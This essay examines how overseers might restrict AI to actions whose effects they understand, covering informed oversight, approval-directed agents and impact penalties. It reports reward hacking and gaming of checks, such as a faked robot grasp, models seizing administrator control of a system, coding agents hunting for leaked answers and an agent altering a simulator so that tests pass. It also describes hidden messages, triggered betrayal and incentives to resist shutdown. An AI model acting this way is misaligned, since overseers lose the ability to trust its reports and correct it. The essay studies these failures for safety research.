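# Can an AI Be Restricted to Actions Whose Effects Its Overseer Understands?

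## The rule and the problem it is meant to solve

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person, or a system acting for people, judges what an AI does and can correct or stop it. This is fairly simple while the person knows more than the AI. It gets harder once the AI knows more about chemistry, software or law than any of its supervisors, because they can no longer tell a good proposal from one that only looks good. A natural safety rule is then to let the AI do only what its supervisor understands, much as a cautious manager might do with a new employee. But the rule is hard to define precisely, because every action has some effects that people foresee and others that they do not.

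The agent is the AI that proposes or takes actions. The overseer is the person, group, or software, such as a set of automatic tests, that judges those actions.

### How rewards go wrong

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts it to take actions like the well-rewarded ones more often. The method is attractive largely because nobody has to show the agent how to do the task. However, someone must decide what to reward, and that decision rarely captures everything the designers care about. The result is reward hacking, in which the agent gets a high reward through behaviour the designers did not want.

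OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simple case in which a robot misled the people judging it. The researchers showed a person pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which clip came closer to the goal. An algorithm worked out a reward function that best explained the answers, and the agent was trained on that reward by reinforcement learning. About 900 judgments, which took less than an hour of the person's time, were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. But a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned instead to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers were able to fix this because somebody noticed it, and they added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth.

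Some of the robot's movements happened to look like grasping, and training made them more common because the judges rewarded them. This required no intention to deceive. The same process applies to errors of every kind. Training tends to remove only the errors that the overseer catches, because the others don't lower the reward. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which considers AI agents doing safety research, therefore predicts that optimisation will concentrate the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

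Suppose an agent can find 1,000 ways to do a job, 100 of them have a serious hidden flaw, and the overseer spots and rejects 95 of those. Five flawed options remain alongside 900 sound ones. An agent that picked at random from these would choose a flawed one about once in 180 tries. But a trained agent picks the option with the highest rating. If the flaws make the work look better, as when a shortcut finishes early or a grip seems perfect, the five flawed options may be rated highest. The overseer would then approve a flawed action nearly every time, despite catching 95% of flaws.

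Reward hacking is now a routine problem in the most capable systems. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) finds that the hacks are growing more sophisticated as models improve, although the evidence is mixed on whether better models hack more often. Asking models not to hack does not help much. In one 2025 test by the evaluation group METR, adding "Please do not reward hack" to the instructions lowered the rate only from 80% to 70%. Overseers can also miss the behaviour for a long time. Rogero recounts how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months in 2026 before a crash alerted the company. The models first used the system to pass messages and later had administrator control of it. Training continued during this period and reinforced the behaviour.

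### The informed oversight problem

One response is to find a better-informed overseer, who would have to know everything the agent knows about how good an action is. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called this condition informed oversight and used two examples to show why it is hard to meet.

In the first, an overseer wants an agent to produce original art, and the agent delivers a painting the overseer likes. Whether the painting is original depends on how the agent made it, particularly which existing works it drew on, and the overseer can't see this in the painting. If the agent consulted a stored library of pictures, the overseer could check which ones it looked at. If the agent absorbed the pictures during training, so that traces of them are spread across its parameters, there may be no list to check. An overseer who sees only the finished work must then reward a plagiarized painting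 as much as an original one.

Software developers now face almost the same problem as in the art example. They commonly train coding agents by giving them a fault to repair and running hidden tests on the repaired code. A copied fix passes those tests as easily as one the agent worked out itself. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave current coding models 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects, with the network blocked and all later versions of the code removed. Nearly every model still searched for the published answer, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. The searches spread from the project's version history to its raw storage and then to the rest of the disk. Because the answers weren't there, the experiment measured only attempts to copy, not successes. Gui suspects that the models learned the habit in training environments where the answer did leak.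 If so, the overseers there had been rewarding plagiarism without knowing it.

In Christiano's other illustration, an agent defends a computer network against attackers, and the overseer gives a high reward when no attack seems to have happened. The overseer has all the data, since it can watch every bit that crosses the network, but this is almost no help because a stream of bits can look innocuous and still do enormous damage. To reward the agent for keeping the network safe, the overseer would have to recognise any trouble the agent itself might deliberately cause, which requires understanding the traffic as well as the agent does.

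Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why a smarter overseer may not solve this. Let U(y) be the true value of the agent's output y, and B(y) the reward the overseer gives it. Maximising B amounts to maximising U only if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to the agent, meaning that the agent cannot predict the direction of the overseer's errors. Even a clever overseer can fail to give such an estimate, simply because the agent had thoughts while producing y that the overseer did not have.

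Arbital gives the example of a Sudoku with many solutions. The agent hands over a partly filled grid, and the overseer wants to know whether it can be completed. The overseer can solve the original puzzle, but most of its solutions do not match the agent's grid, so they don't show whether that grid can be completed. The agent could resolve this by showing its full solution. In a harder example, the overseer wants pictures of cats with no secret messages encoded in them. It cannot detect such messages, so it has to give every picture the same score, and the agent has no incentive to leave them out. There is also no demonstration as short as a Sudoku solution that would show a picture contains no message.

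Modern training makes such gaps likely. It adjusts an agent's parameters in whatever way improves performance, and the agent picks up regularities that nobody wrote down. An overseer given the same training data may not learn the same things from it. Letting the overseer inspect the agent's reasoning would be better, but as Arbital points out, the overseer would need to understand something about how the agent's mind works.

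### Judging the action instead of the result

In 2014 Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, a different way of using an overseer's judgment. He imagined a human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Hugh here gives foresight approval: he rates an action by what he expects to follow from it, before seeing any results. The usual alternative is outcome feedback, a rating or reward based on what actually happened. Both concern consequences, so the contrast is easy to miss. A little notation helps. Let r(o) be the score that Hugh attaches to an outcome o. A capable agent that pursues good outcomes picks the action a with the largest value of

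Σ P(o | a) · r(o)

where the sum runs over all outcomes and P(o | a) is the actual probability of outcome o after action a. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use essentially this set-up for what they call a consequentialist objective. If Hugh rates actions by their expected consequences, and Arthur can predict Hugh's ratings, Arthur picks the action with the largest value of

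Σ H(o | a) · r(o)

where H(o | a) is the probability that Hugh would assign. The scores have not changed. Hugh's forecast has replaced the facts.

Christiano used chess to show that such an agent falls short of the best possible one. An approval-directed Arthur plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when Arthur knows better ones. Suppose a queen sacrifice would win 90% of the time, but Hugh sees only a lost queen and puts the chance at 10%. A quiet knight move would win 60% of the time, and Hugh judges it correctly. Outcome feedback favours the sacrifice, by 0.9 to 0.6, while foresight approval favours the knight move, by 0.6 to 0.1. Arthur gets no credit for benefits Hugh cannot anticipate, so Arthur does not pursue them. Christiano acknowledged that the quality of Arthur's decisions cannot exceed the lesser of Arthur's ability and Hugh's, but he hoped to raise that limit over time by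 strengthening overseer and agent together.

Hugh misses the queen sacrifice because he cannot foresee its benefit, but for the same reason an agent earns no reward from schemes he would never have thought of. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. Under foresight approval, the agent would be rewarded for loosening the thresholds only if an engineer rated that action highly in advance, which a competent engineer would not do.

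In much the same way, the agent loses its incentive to manipulate the overseer. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics*, follows Abram Demski's argument that brainwashing a person is an excellent plan for an agent that maximises the evaluation the person will eventually give, but scores terribly if the person as he is now evaluates the plan. Byrnes defends this intuition but rejects IDA, the scheme by which Christiano hoped to build approval-directed agents, and admits that he has no working design to replace it. MONA, a training method from 2025, also relies on approval given in advance.

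Foresight approval does not solve the informed oversight problem. Hugh can overrate an action because he has misunderstood it, and Arthur will tend to find such actions because he is looking for the highest rating. In the network example, Hugh might well approve a stream of unreadable traffic because nothing about it looks wrong. The rule is a further restriction meant to prevent this: *an overseer should approve an action only if it understands the action's effects well enough to judge them, and should give a low rating to everything else.* Under this rule, the unreadable traffic gets a low rating. On a strict reading, so does an action when the only reason to approve it is that it worked last time, although in 2019 researchers were already disputing what the rule means.

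### Four questions for any version of the rule

Impact penalties, requests for explanations, machine-checked proofs and several other proposals can each serve as a way of making the rule precise. They differ so much in form that comparing them requires a fixed set of questions:

1. What separates permitted actions from forbidden ones?
2. Whose knowledge draws that line?
3. What does the restriction guarantee, and on what assumptions?
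4. How much capability does it cost?

Approval-directed agents are a convenient test case. Arthur may take whichever available action Hugh would rate highest, so a poor action is allowed if the alternatives look worse. What is allowed depends on Hugh's knowledge, or more exactly on Arthur's prediction of Hugh's judgment. If the prediction is accurate, Arthur never takes an action that Hugh would have rated below another available one, but the action may still turn out badly. In the chess example, the restriction lowered the system's chance of winning by 30 percentage points. In a field where Hugh knows very little, it could remove nearly all of the system's useful performance. Byrnes imagines an AI that is working on futuristic nanotechnology and considers a plan based on concepts its supervisor has never met. The supervisor cannot rate the plan because it is gibberish to him.

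Christiano illustrated the resulting choice with an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. The overseer can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or keep refusing such proposals and give up many things the AI could have done. Marklund and colleagues give the strongest argument for approving, which is that a designer who rewards outcomes can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

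This loss is a safety problem as well as an economic one, because a restriction protects people only while developers keep it in place, and a developer whose product falls behind has a reason to drop it. In the discussion of Byrnes's post, one reader objected to limiting an AI's intelligence for safety because "someone will just copy your design and remove the limit". Some restrictions might still last, since developers might accept a small enough loss or a law might impose it on all of them at once. The loss may also be smaller than it appears. Marklund and colleagues prove, under explicit assumptions about the environment, that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed outcome-based objective tends to cause a catastrophe, and that limiting its capability by the right amount both avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results. If their assumptions hold, a developer could not have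 safely obtained some of the performance it gives up. But competitors may doubt the assumptions, and the better performance will be visible well before the catastrophe.

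## What it could mean to understand an action

In 2019 Wei Dai, a cryptographer and longtime writer on AI alignment, questioned Christiano about the rule in the comments on his essay *Thoughts on Reward Engineering*. Dai had read Christiano's account of informed oversight and could not see why the problem was hard. He asked why the overseer doesn't just give a low rating to any proposal whose rationale it can't follow. That would limit the agent to its overseer's level, but Christiano already planned to raise that level in steps, each time giving the overseer copies of the latest agent as assistants.

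Christiano doubted that this would help soon enough. Suppose some action X reliably turns out well, but finding out why is very hard. He thought that much intelligent human behaviour relies on regularities of this kind. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. An overseer who rejects every action it cannot explain must reject X. By the time a stronger overseer can explain X, the agent will also be stronger and will have found some action Y that works for even more obscure reasons.

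Dai replied that to "understand" an action, the overseer only has to see for itself that the action is good. It need not be able to give a reason, and a record of good results could be enough. Christiano objected that accepting "well it worked, didn't it?" brings back the original problem, because the agent may know that the action only appeared to work.

He also raised the more basic objection that any real action has many consequences people understand and many they don't, and the overseer can never rule out others it knows nothing about. So an overseer instructed to accept only what it understands still doesn't know which ratings to give.

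Dai then suggested that the overseer imagine it had thought of the action on its own, and ask how much it would approve. The overseer would sometimes approve actions with bad effects it had not foreseen, but people already do that when they make their own decisions. Christiano answered that someone who makes a sophisticated decision normally knows why it works, because they used that understanding to reach it. He allowed for two exceptions, luck and a very powerful search, and considered powerful searches dangerous no matter who runs them.

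Picking the best-rated of many options tends to select flaws that the overseer misses, as in the earlier example of 1,000 ways to do a job. An engineer who thinks of ten ideas will rarely include one with such a flaw, but an agent that considers a million almost certainly will. The engineer could honestly say "I would have approved this if I had thought of it" about an idea from either source, but the statement is much weaker evidence that the agent's idea is good.

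Dai was not fully persuaded that people understand their own decisions. For example, someone with an imperfect detector of network attacks might try many defences and increasingly use one that stops the alarms, even though it only keeps the detector from registering the attacks. This can happen without anyone trying to deceive anyone. Christiano had by then conceded that "stuff like X has had good consequences in the past" is too important a kind of reasoning to leave out. An overseer that uses it runs this risk even under foresight approval, but avoiding it would sacrifice a lot of capability.

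Another participant described an agent that would get past the rule of giving confusing proposals low ratings. It searches for a plan that serves a malicious goal, looks good to the overseer and comes with an ordinary explanation, so the overseer isn't confused by it. Dai expected further training to remove the malice, since a similar agent that cared slightly more about approval and slightly less about the malicious goal would get better ratings. The reply was that reinforcement learning isn't guaranteed to find that higher-rated agent. Whoever is right about training, the example shows that an overseer can feel no confusion about an action and still not understand it.

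### One action, several descriptions

Philosophers encountered Christiano's basic difficulty decades earlier, when trying to explain what it is to act intentionally. In *Intention* (1957), G. E. M. Anscombe describes a man moving his arm up and down. Someone has contaminated a house's water source, so by moving his arm the man works a pump, fills the house's water tank, and poisons the people inside. These are four descriptions of one action. If nobody has told him about the poison, he knows that he is filling the tank but not that he is poisoning anyone.

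Donald Davidson gave a more everyday example in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). A man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler that he is home. Wanting light was his reason for illuminating the room but not for alerting the prowler, even though he did both with one movement of his finger.

Approval depends on descriptions in the same way. An overseer who approves "fill the tank" has not approved "poison the household", even if the same action does both. So the question of whether the overseer understands an action has no definite answer until someone specifies which descriptions count. But the agent carries out the whole action, including the parts nobody thought to describe.

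Medical ethics faces this problem in practice, because doctors need a patient's consent and no patient can grasp everything about an operation. In *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), the philosopher Onora O'Neill points out that people consent to a proposition, and that their consent does not extend to what the proposition implies or causes. A patient who agrees to surgery has not thereby agreed to an infection that follows. O'Neill concludes that fully specific consent is unattainable and that consent procedures should aim to protect patients from deception and coercion. To that end, patients should control how much information they receive and be able to withdraw their consent.

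Only part of this advice is useful to the overseer of an AI. Withdrawing approval helps if the action can still be stopped or undone, but the overseer was already trying to get protection against deception.

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp require only substantial understanding of an action, a standard that people can meet. Full understanding would cover every relevant description of the action and of its foreseeable consequences. Substantial understanding covers only the material descriptions, which are those the person deciding would consider important to the decision. A small risk of stiff fingers might be material to a pianist but not to a retired lawyer.

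This is probably the closest existing model for the rule, and the overseer could adopt it almost word for word. But it relies on the surgeon, who usually knows the main risks, has a professional and legal duty to mention them, and mostly wants the patient to do well. A patient who has never heard of a complication can still learn of it from the surgeon. An agent trained to win approval has an incentive to leave out the description that would get its proposal rejected, and the overseer cannot ask about an effect it has never heard of.

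### Lead in Washington's drinking water

When Washington, D.C. changed how its drinking water was disinfected, competent people approved the change for good reasons but missed an important effect. The Washington Aqueduct, a division of the US Army Corps of Engineers that treats the city's water, used to rely on free chlorine to kill germs in the pipes. Chlorine also reacts with natural organic matter in the water to form by-products such as trihalomethanes, some of which may cause cancer. The federal government tightened the limits on these by-products in 1998. In November 2000 the Aqueduct switched to chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia that produces far less of them, and their levels fell as intended.

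The amount of lead in Washington's tap water rose. In the year to June 2001, a tenth of samples had more than 8 parts per billion of lead, and in the following year a tenth had more than 75. Federal rules require a utility to act if more than a tenth of the taps it samples exceed 15. Most residents learned of the problem only in January 2004, from *The Washington Post*. *Elevated Blood Lead in Young Children Due to Lead-Contaminated Drinking Water* (Edwards, Triantafyllidou and Best, 2009) compared blood tests from before and after the rise. Among children aged 1.3 years or younger, high blood lead was more than four times as common in 2001–2003 as in 2000.

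The lead came from plumbing, mainly the old lead pipes that connected many houses to the water mains. Minerals form a crust on the inside of such pipes. Over the years, free chlorine, a strong oxidant, had turned much of the crust in Washington's pipes into lead dioxide, which hardly dissolves. Chloramine is a weaker oxidant and could not keep the lead in that form, so the crust changed into lead compounds that dissolve more easily, and these entered the water.

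*Evidence that Monochloramine Disinfectant Could Lead to Elevated Pb Levels in Drinking Water* (Switzer et al., 2006) reports the same contrast in a laboratory. A film of lead half a micrometre thick dissolved almost completely in a chloramine solution, but in a chlorine solution it developed a protective coating of lead dioxide. In 2004 the Aqueduct began adding orthophosphate, which also forms a protective mineral layer, and in 2005 the city's samples were back within the federal limit.

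Specialists had little chance to warn the city about this mechanism. In 2001, a year after the switch, Michael Schock and colleagues presented a conference paper on the role of lead dioxide, describing that role as "hitherto unrecognized".

### Five definitions

Suppose that an AI had proposed the switch in 2000 and that the city's water engineers were its overseer. Whether they understood the proposal depends on which of these definitions applies. The overseer understands an action if it:

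1. foresees all of the action's effects;
2. foresees its effects on a chosen list of things that matter;
3. can see that the action is good, without necessarily being able to explain why;
4. knows why the action works;
5. knows everything the agent knows about how good the action is.

An overseer that had to foresee every effect would have refused the switch. It would also have had to refuse to go on using chlorine, which was coating the city's pipes with lead dioxide without the engineers' knowledge. Doing nothing has unforeseen effects too, so this definition leaves the overseer with no permitted option at all. (Chaotic systems such as the weather, in which tiny disturbances grow, make a similar difficulty for impact penalties.)

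A list is much more practical, and it is roughly how governments regulate water. The engineers' list would have included germs, by-products, copper and some known drawbacks of chloramine, which kills aquarium fish and is dangerous to dialysis patients if it gets into their machines. It would also have included lead, because the federal limit dated from 1991. So the engineers in Washington could have had the right list and still made the wrong forecast. The usual worry about lists, that they omit something important, does not explain what happened there.

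This shows that "foresees" is ambiguous. The engineers could have met the standard and approved the switch if a confident forecast is enough. If the forecast must be correct, they did not meet it, but they had no way of knowing that at the time. To be usable, the definition has to say what evidence must support a forecast. For example, it might have required the engineers to run chloramine-treated water for several months through old lead pipes dug up from the city's streets, which would quite possibly have revealed the problem. That delay is reasonable for a water system, but hardly for an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day.

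Dai's proposal requires only that the overseer see that the action is good, so it would easily have allowed the switch. Some American cities had used chloramine for decades, and an experienced engineer could have approved it on that record alone. The early fall in by-products would have added to the engineer's confidence. But the record was a guide to Washington only to the extent that its pipes were similar to those cities' pipes, and the engineers did not know that the similarity depended on lead dioxide. Of the definitions that rely on the overseer's own knowledge, this one loses the least capability. It would have permitted aspirin in 1950, for instance. It also gives the least protection, since an agent can look for actions whose results are good wherever people check.

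Even a requirement that the overseer know why the action works would not have ruled out the switch to chloramine, because the engineers did know why it would work. Chloramine is a less reactive, weaker oxidant than free chlorine, so it forms fewer by-products with organic matter. But because it is weaker, it also let the lead crust dissolve, which released the lead. In Anscombe's terms, the engineers understood the switch as "using a weaker oxidant to limit by-products" but not as "removing what keeps the lead crust from dissolving".

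Knowing why something works is still useful because it exposes false successes. Anyone who knew why the alarms had stopped in Dai's network example would have rejected the defence immediately. This knowledge helps less with side effects, since a person can know how something produces a benefit without knowing what else it does. A rule based on this definition would have kept aspirin off the market until 1971 but still allowed chloramine into Washington's pipes.

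### Knowing everything the agent knows

On the remaining definition, whether the engineers understood the switch depends on what the AI knew. If the AI knew nothing about lead dioxide either, the engineers would have met the standard and approved the switch, and children would have drunk the lead. The definition does not protect against ignorance that the overseer and the AI share. If the AI had learned from other cities' records that such a switch can raise lead levels, a fully informed overseer would also have known this and could have refused the switch or insisted on adding orthophosphate from the start.

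This guarantee deals with the specific danger that makes an AI's proposals worse than a colleague's, even if it looks weak. The danger is that the AI could exploit a gap in the overseer's knowledge. If there is no gap, the remaining mistakes are ones the overseer might have made on its own with the same information. This is roughly what Dai hoped to get by asking "what if I had thought of this myself?"

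It is hard to say what an AI knows. The warning about lead might exist only as a pattern in millions of parameters. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano (2019) attempted a definition that covers such cases. He compares a question-answering system A, which could be a team of people with AI assistants, with a computation C, which could be the agent. An observer can find out what A believes by asking it. C may have no language or may answer dishonestly, so the observer has to infer its beliefs from what it does. For example, if a program outputs 1 when given a certain number, and would have output 0 had the number not been prime, the observer can credit the program with knowing that the number is prime.

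Christiano requires the overseer to compete with the beliefs that *any* reasonable method of inference would attribute to C, rather than choosing one method as correct. A method is unreasonable if it does the hard part of working out those beliefs itself instead of finding them in C. In the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, Rohin Shah gives the example of a program that answers "yes" to every question. It will say "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it would be silly to credit the program with knowing the theorem.

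The next step is to say when one set of beliefs is better informed than another. It would be too much to require more accuracy on every question, because learning a true fact sometimes makes a particular estimate worse. Someone who hears that a friend's flight has landed on time will become more confident that she will make it to dinner, and then she gets stuck in traffic. Christiano instead defines "better informed" from the viewpoint of a third party, who can be called the judge. Let E be the judge's expectations, E₁ the overseer's and E₂ those attributed to the agent. The overseer's beliefs dominate the agent's if, for every quantity X with a limited range and every suitably simple piece of information Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

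E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

In words, the judge's best guess about X is always the estimate the judge expects from the overseer, even after learning the agent's estimate. Let X be the number of Washington homes that will exceed the lead limit after the switch. Suppose the judge learns that the overseer estimates 500 and that the agent's behaviour implies an estimate of 20,000. If the judge's estimate moves above 500, the judge thinks the agent may have information the overseer has missed, so the overseer does not dominate the agent. If the judge stays at 500, the judge must think the overseer has already taken account of whatever led to the agent's estimate.

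Christiano says that A epistemically dominates C when this holds for all the beliefs that reasonable methods attribute to C. No fixed overseer could dominate every possible computation, so he imagines a family of overseers, one for each computation. Each overseer is only slightly more powerful than its computation and may be able to inspect it. The family is universal if every overseer dominates its computation. The condition is closely related to Arbital's requirement that the agent not be able to predict the direction of the overseer's errors.

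If an overseer did dominate its agent, the rewards would be correct. In Shah's summary of the argument, the overseer rewards each action according to how good it expects the action to be. The agent chooses action *a* over action *b* because *a* earns more reward, so the overseer must expect *a* to be better. Anyone who trusts the overseer's beliefs above the agent's and their own must then also expect *a* to be better. An agent that has copied a passage from a book knows that it did so, so the overseer knows too and can lower the reward.

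Dai suspected that this would require the overseer to reverse-engineer the whole agent. Training would then amount to programming the agent by hand, which would be so slow that it could hardly compete with ordinary machine learning. Christiano answered that the overseer needs to know the facts the agent knows but does not need to understand fully how the agent works. His example was linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. A computer finds the line far more easily than a person adjusting it by hand, but Christiano thought the result probably contains no knowledge the person lacks. The person can use it safely without following the arithmetic. An agent can therefore save its overseer much work without knowing anything the overseer does not.

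The definition also gives a more careful answer to "well it worked, didn't it?" Christiano allows a universal overseer to rely on an intuition because it has worked, and he discusses the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for stating theorems without proof. If Ramanujan's intuitions keep passing when other people check them, it is reasonable to trust his next claim of the same kind. Once the same intuitions also suggest things that nobody can check, the overseer has to compare the hypothesis that the source produces true statements with the hypothesis that it does so only where someone can check them.

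Dai worried that the second hypothesis might keep a probability of almost 50%, which would be unsafe in a scheme that relies on many such judgments. Even at 1% each, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred independent sources was unreliable. Christiano asked where the 50% came from, and replied that such a source is probably not catastrophic unless it is actively working to push the system off course, for example by telling the truth to earn trust that it can exploit later. To dominate that source, the overseer would have to know about its plan. This is a fair answer to Dai's arithmetic, but it makes the overseer's safety depend on detecting a hidden motive, which may be the hardest fact to extract.

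Nobody knows how to build such an overseer in general. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano describes an agent that answers questions by simulating a room atom by atom, with two people, Alice and Bob, inside it. The simulation arguably contains a great deal of knowledge about Alice and Bob, but the overseer sees only atoms and has to work out which of them make up a person and what that person is doing. In another example, an agent predicts the stock market by finding a large table of numbers that satisfies certain constraints. The numbers correspond to facts about the world, but they aren't labeled. Christiano hoped that the overseer could find the right labels because they would explain both why the numbers fit the constraints and why the predictions succeed. He called this speculative, and he remained much more worried about opaque computations that "just work" than about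 agents whose reasons the overseer could follow.

Domination also depends on who is judging. Christiano notes that a debate decided by Alice cannot be universal from his own perspective unless he believes Alice knows everything he knows. A corrosion chemist who already suspected that lead dioxide lined Washington's pipes would have had no reason to defer to the city's engineers, even if they had learned everything their AI knew. Shah points out another weakness in the definition. It depends on whom the judge trusts, so it can be met even when the overseer relies on an invalid argument, as long as the judge finds that argument convincing.

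An agent can also be dangerous in ways it does not know about. Shah describes an agent that behaves well until it learns that somebody has factored RSA-2048, a huge number whose factors nobody has been able to find, and then turns on its overseer. During training the agent may hold no belief about what it will do in that case, so an overseer who shares all of its beliefs would not learn of the danger. Evan Hubinger, whose argument Shah also summarises, adds that training could search for a way to betray the overseer and store only the result in the agent, like an entry in a table. Few people would call such an entry a belief. Hubinger concludes that the overseer must dominate the entire training process as well as the finished agent.

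The simulated robot that held its hand in front of the camera may be a small example of the same thing. If it had no information showing that its judges were seeing a false grasp, an overseer with all the robot's information could have kept rewarding it.

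## Penalties for changing the world too much

Another way to deal with effects that the overseer does not understand is to keep all of an agent's effects small, an approach researchers call low-impact AI. An agent that barely changes the world cannot do much harm, even if no one can follow its reasoning.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, begin with ordinary goals that become dangerous when a very powerful system pursues them. Shutting down the internet would stop all spam, for instance, and killing a cancer patient would destroy all her cancer cells. A designer could add exceptions to the goal, but the list of exceptions would have to grow with the AI's power. Armstrong and Levinstein propose a general penalty instead. The AI maximises

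U = u − μR

where u is its success at the task, R is its impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They also give u an upper limit that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty. Otherwise a huge gain in paperclips could make up for a huge impact.

### Only predictable effects count

Impact is hard to define because everything an AI does leaves the world's particles in different places ever after. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe the world by a long list of coarser variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange and the rotational speed of Io, a moon of Jupiter. They want millions or even billions of these, so that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. Nobody has to measure the variables. The AI estimates how likely each combination of values V is if someone turns it on (X) and if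 nobody ever does (¬X). One version of R is the largest difference between the two estimates:

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

Armstrong and Levinstein illustrate this with an AI that makes breakfast on the day of a very close election. It serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason he votes for Alice, who wins. The breakfast changed the result, but they do not want it to count as high impact, because many minor things could have swung such an election. If the AI gives Alice a 50% chance of winning with or without the apricots, the difference is zero. If it could predict the voter perfectly, it might put her chance at 100% with the apricots and 0% without them, and the same breakfast would have the largest possible impact.

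The penalty therefore covers only the effects the AI expects, whatever the overseer understands. This answers Christiano's objection that every action has consequences nobody knows about. It can also protect people from harms they would miss, because an AI that foresees such a harm incurs the penalty even if its overseer does not foresee it. But the AI incurs no penalty for an effect that only the overseer foresees.

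The AI's own model of the world determines the penalty, so the AI could reduce the penalty by changing the model. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that the AI has an incentive to make itself "believe" that its impact is low. They consider this incentive even stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward, because a model that understates the AI's impact also frees it to pursue its goals in the real world.

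Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that the more accurately an agent predicts, the more strongly a penalty for changing the world pushes it towards doing nothing. Weather is chaotic, so even walking across a room eventually changes it. An agent with a powerful enough physics simulator would foresee some of these changes and incur a penalty for nearly any movement. Making its predictions worse would be a poor remedy, since the agent needs them to avoid real harm. Lindner and colleagues suggest averaging over all the disturbances that the agent does not cause, though in 2021 they knew of no penalty that worked this way. Tomorrow's exact weather depends on countless other things, so the averaged forecast should look much the same whether or not the agent crosses the room.

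### Choosing a baseline

Armstrong and Levinstein compare an action's effects with a default, or baseline, in which nobody ever turned the AI on. Other baselines are possible, and a poor choice can make an agent behave badly when it would otherwise have behaved well. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) built small grid worlds to show how this happens.

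In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. The simplest baseline for the penalty is the state of the world when the agent started. Once the customer eats the sushi, that state cannot be restored, so agents with this baseline and an otherwise sensible penalty took the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, meaning that the agent stops a change it did not cause.

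A baseline in which the agent never acts removes that incentive, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it leads to offsetting. In another grid world, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it could fall and break. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as an impact. The agent therefore collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt.

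Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced a baseline that avoids both problems in these examples. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment only. The agent receives one penalty, when it moves the vase, so it has no reason to undo the move later. Because some effects take time to appear, the calculation must also compare what would happen later if the agent did nothing after either choice.

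This stepwise baseline has trouble when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road. Doing nothing would crash the car and spill any coffee in it, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling the coffee. A better default would be to follow the road, but somebody has to define such a default for each kind of task.

Offsetting is also sometimes the right thing to do. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. With a stepwise baseline, the agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, even if it closes the door afterwards, so it has no incentive to do so. In 2020, Krakovna and others proposed bringing offsetting back and rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays complete, so that it would close the door but not undo its own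 work. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to resist being shut down. Many tasks, such as running a factory, also have no finished state. They consider the problem unsolved.

### Counting lost options

The designer also has to decide how to measure distance from the baseline. An early method measured only whether the agent could get back to the baseline state. Breaking one vase made that impossible and so received the maximum penalty, which left the agent no reason to avoid breaking more.

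Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues introduced, counts how many options the agent has closed off. Let reach(x, y) be 1 if the agent is already in state y, a smaller number the more steps it needs to get from x to y, and 0 if it can never get there. If s is the actual state, b is the baseline state and there are N possible states, the penalty is

(1/N) Σ max(reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0)

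where the sum runs over every state y. Breaking a hundred vases puts far more states out of reach than breaking one. In a test where a box blocked the agent's way, agents with the older measure pushed it into a corner from which nothing could move it. Agents with relative reachability took a slightly longer route and left the box movable.

The calculation covers every pair of states, so a world with a thousand states has a million pairs. Turner and colleagues replaced the states with a much smaller set of goals in a method called attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, and the agent estimates how well it could achieve each one if it worked on nothing else. Let Qᵢ(a) be its best expected score on goal i after taking action a, and Qᵢ(∅) its best expected score after doing nothing. The penalty is

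Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(∅)

and the agent's reward for the action falls by λ times this amount.

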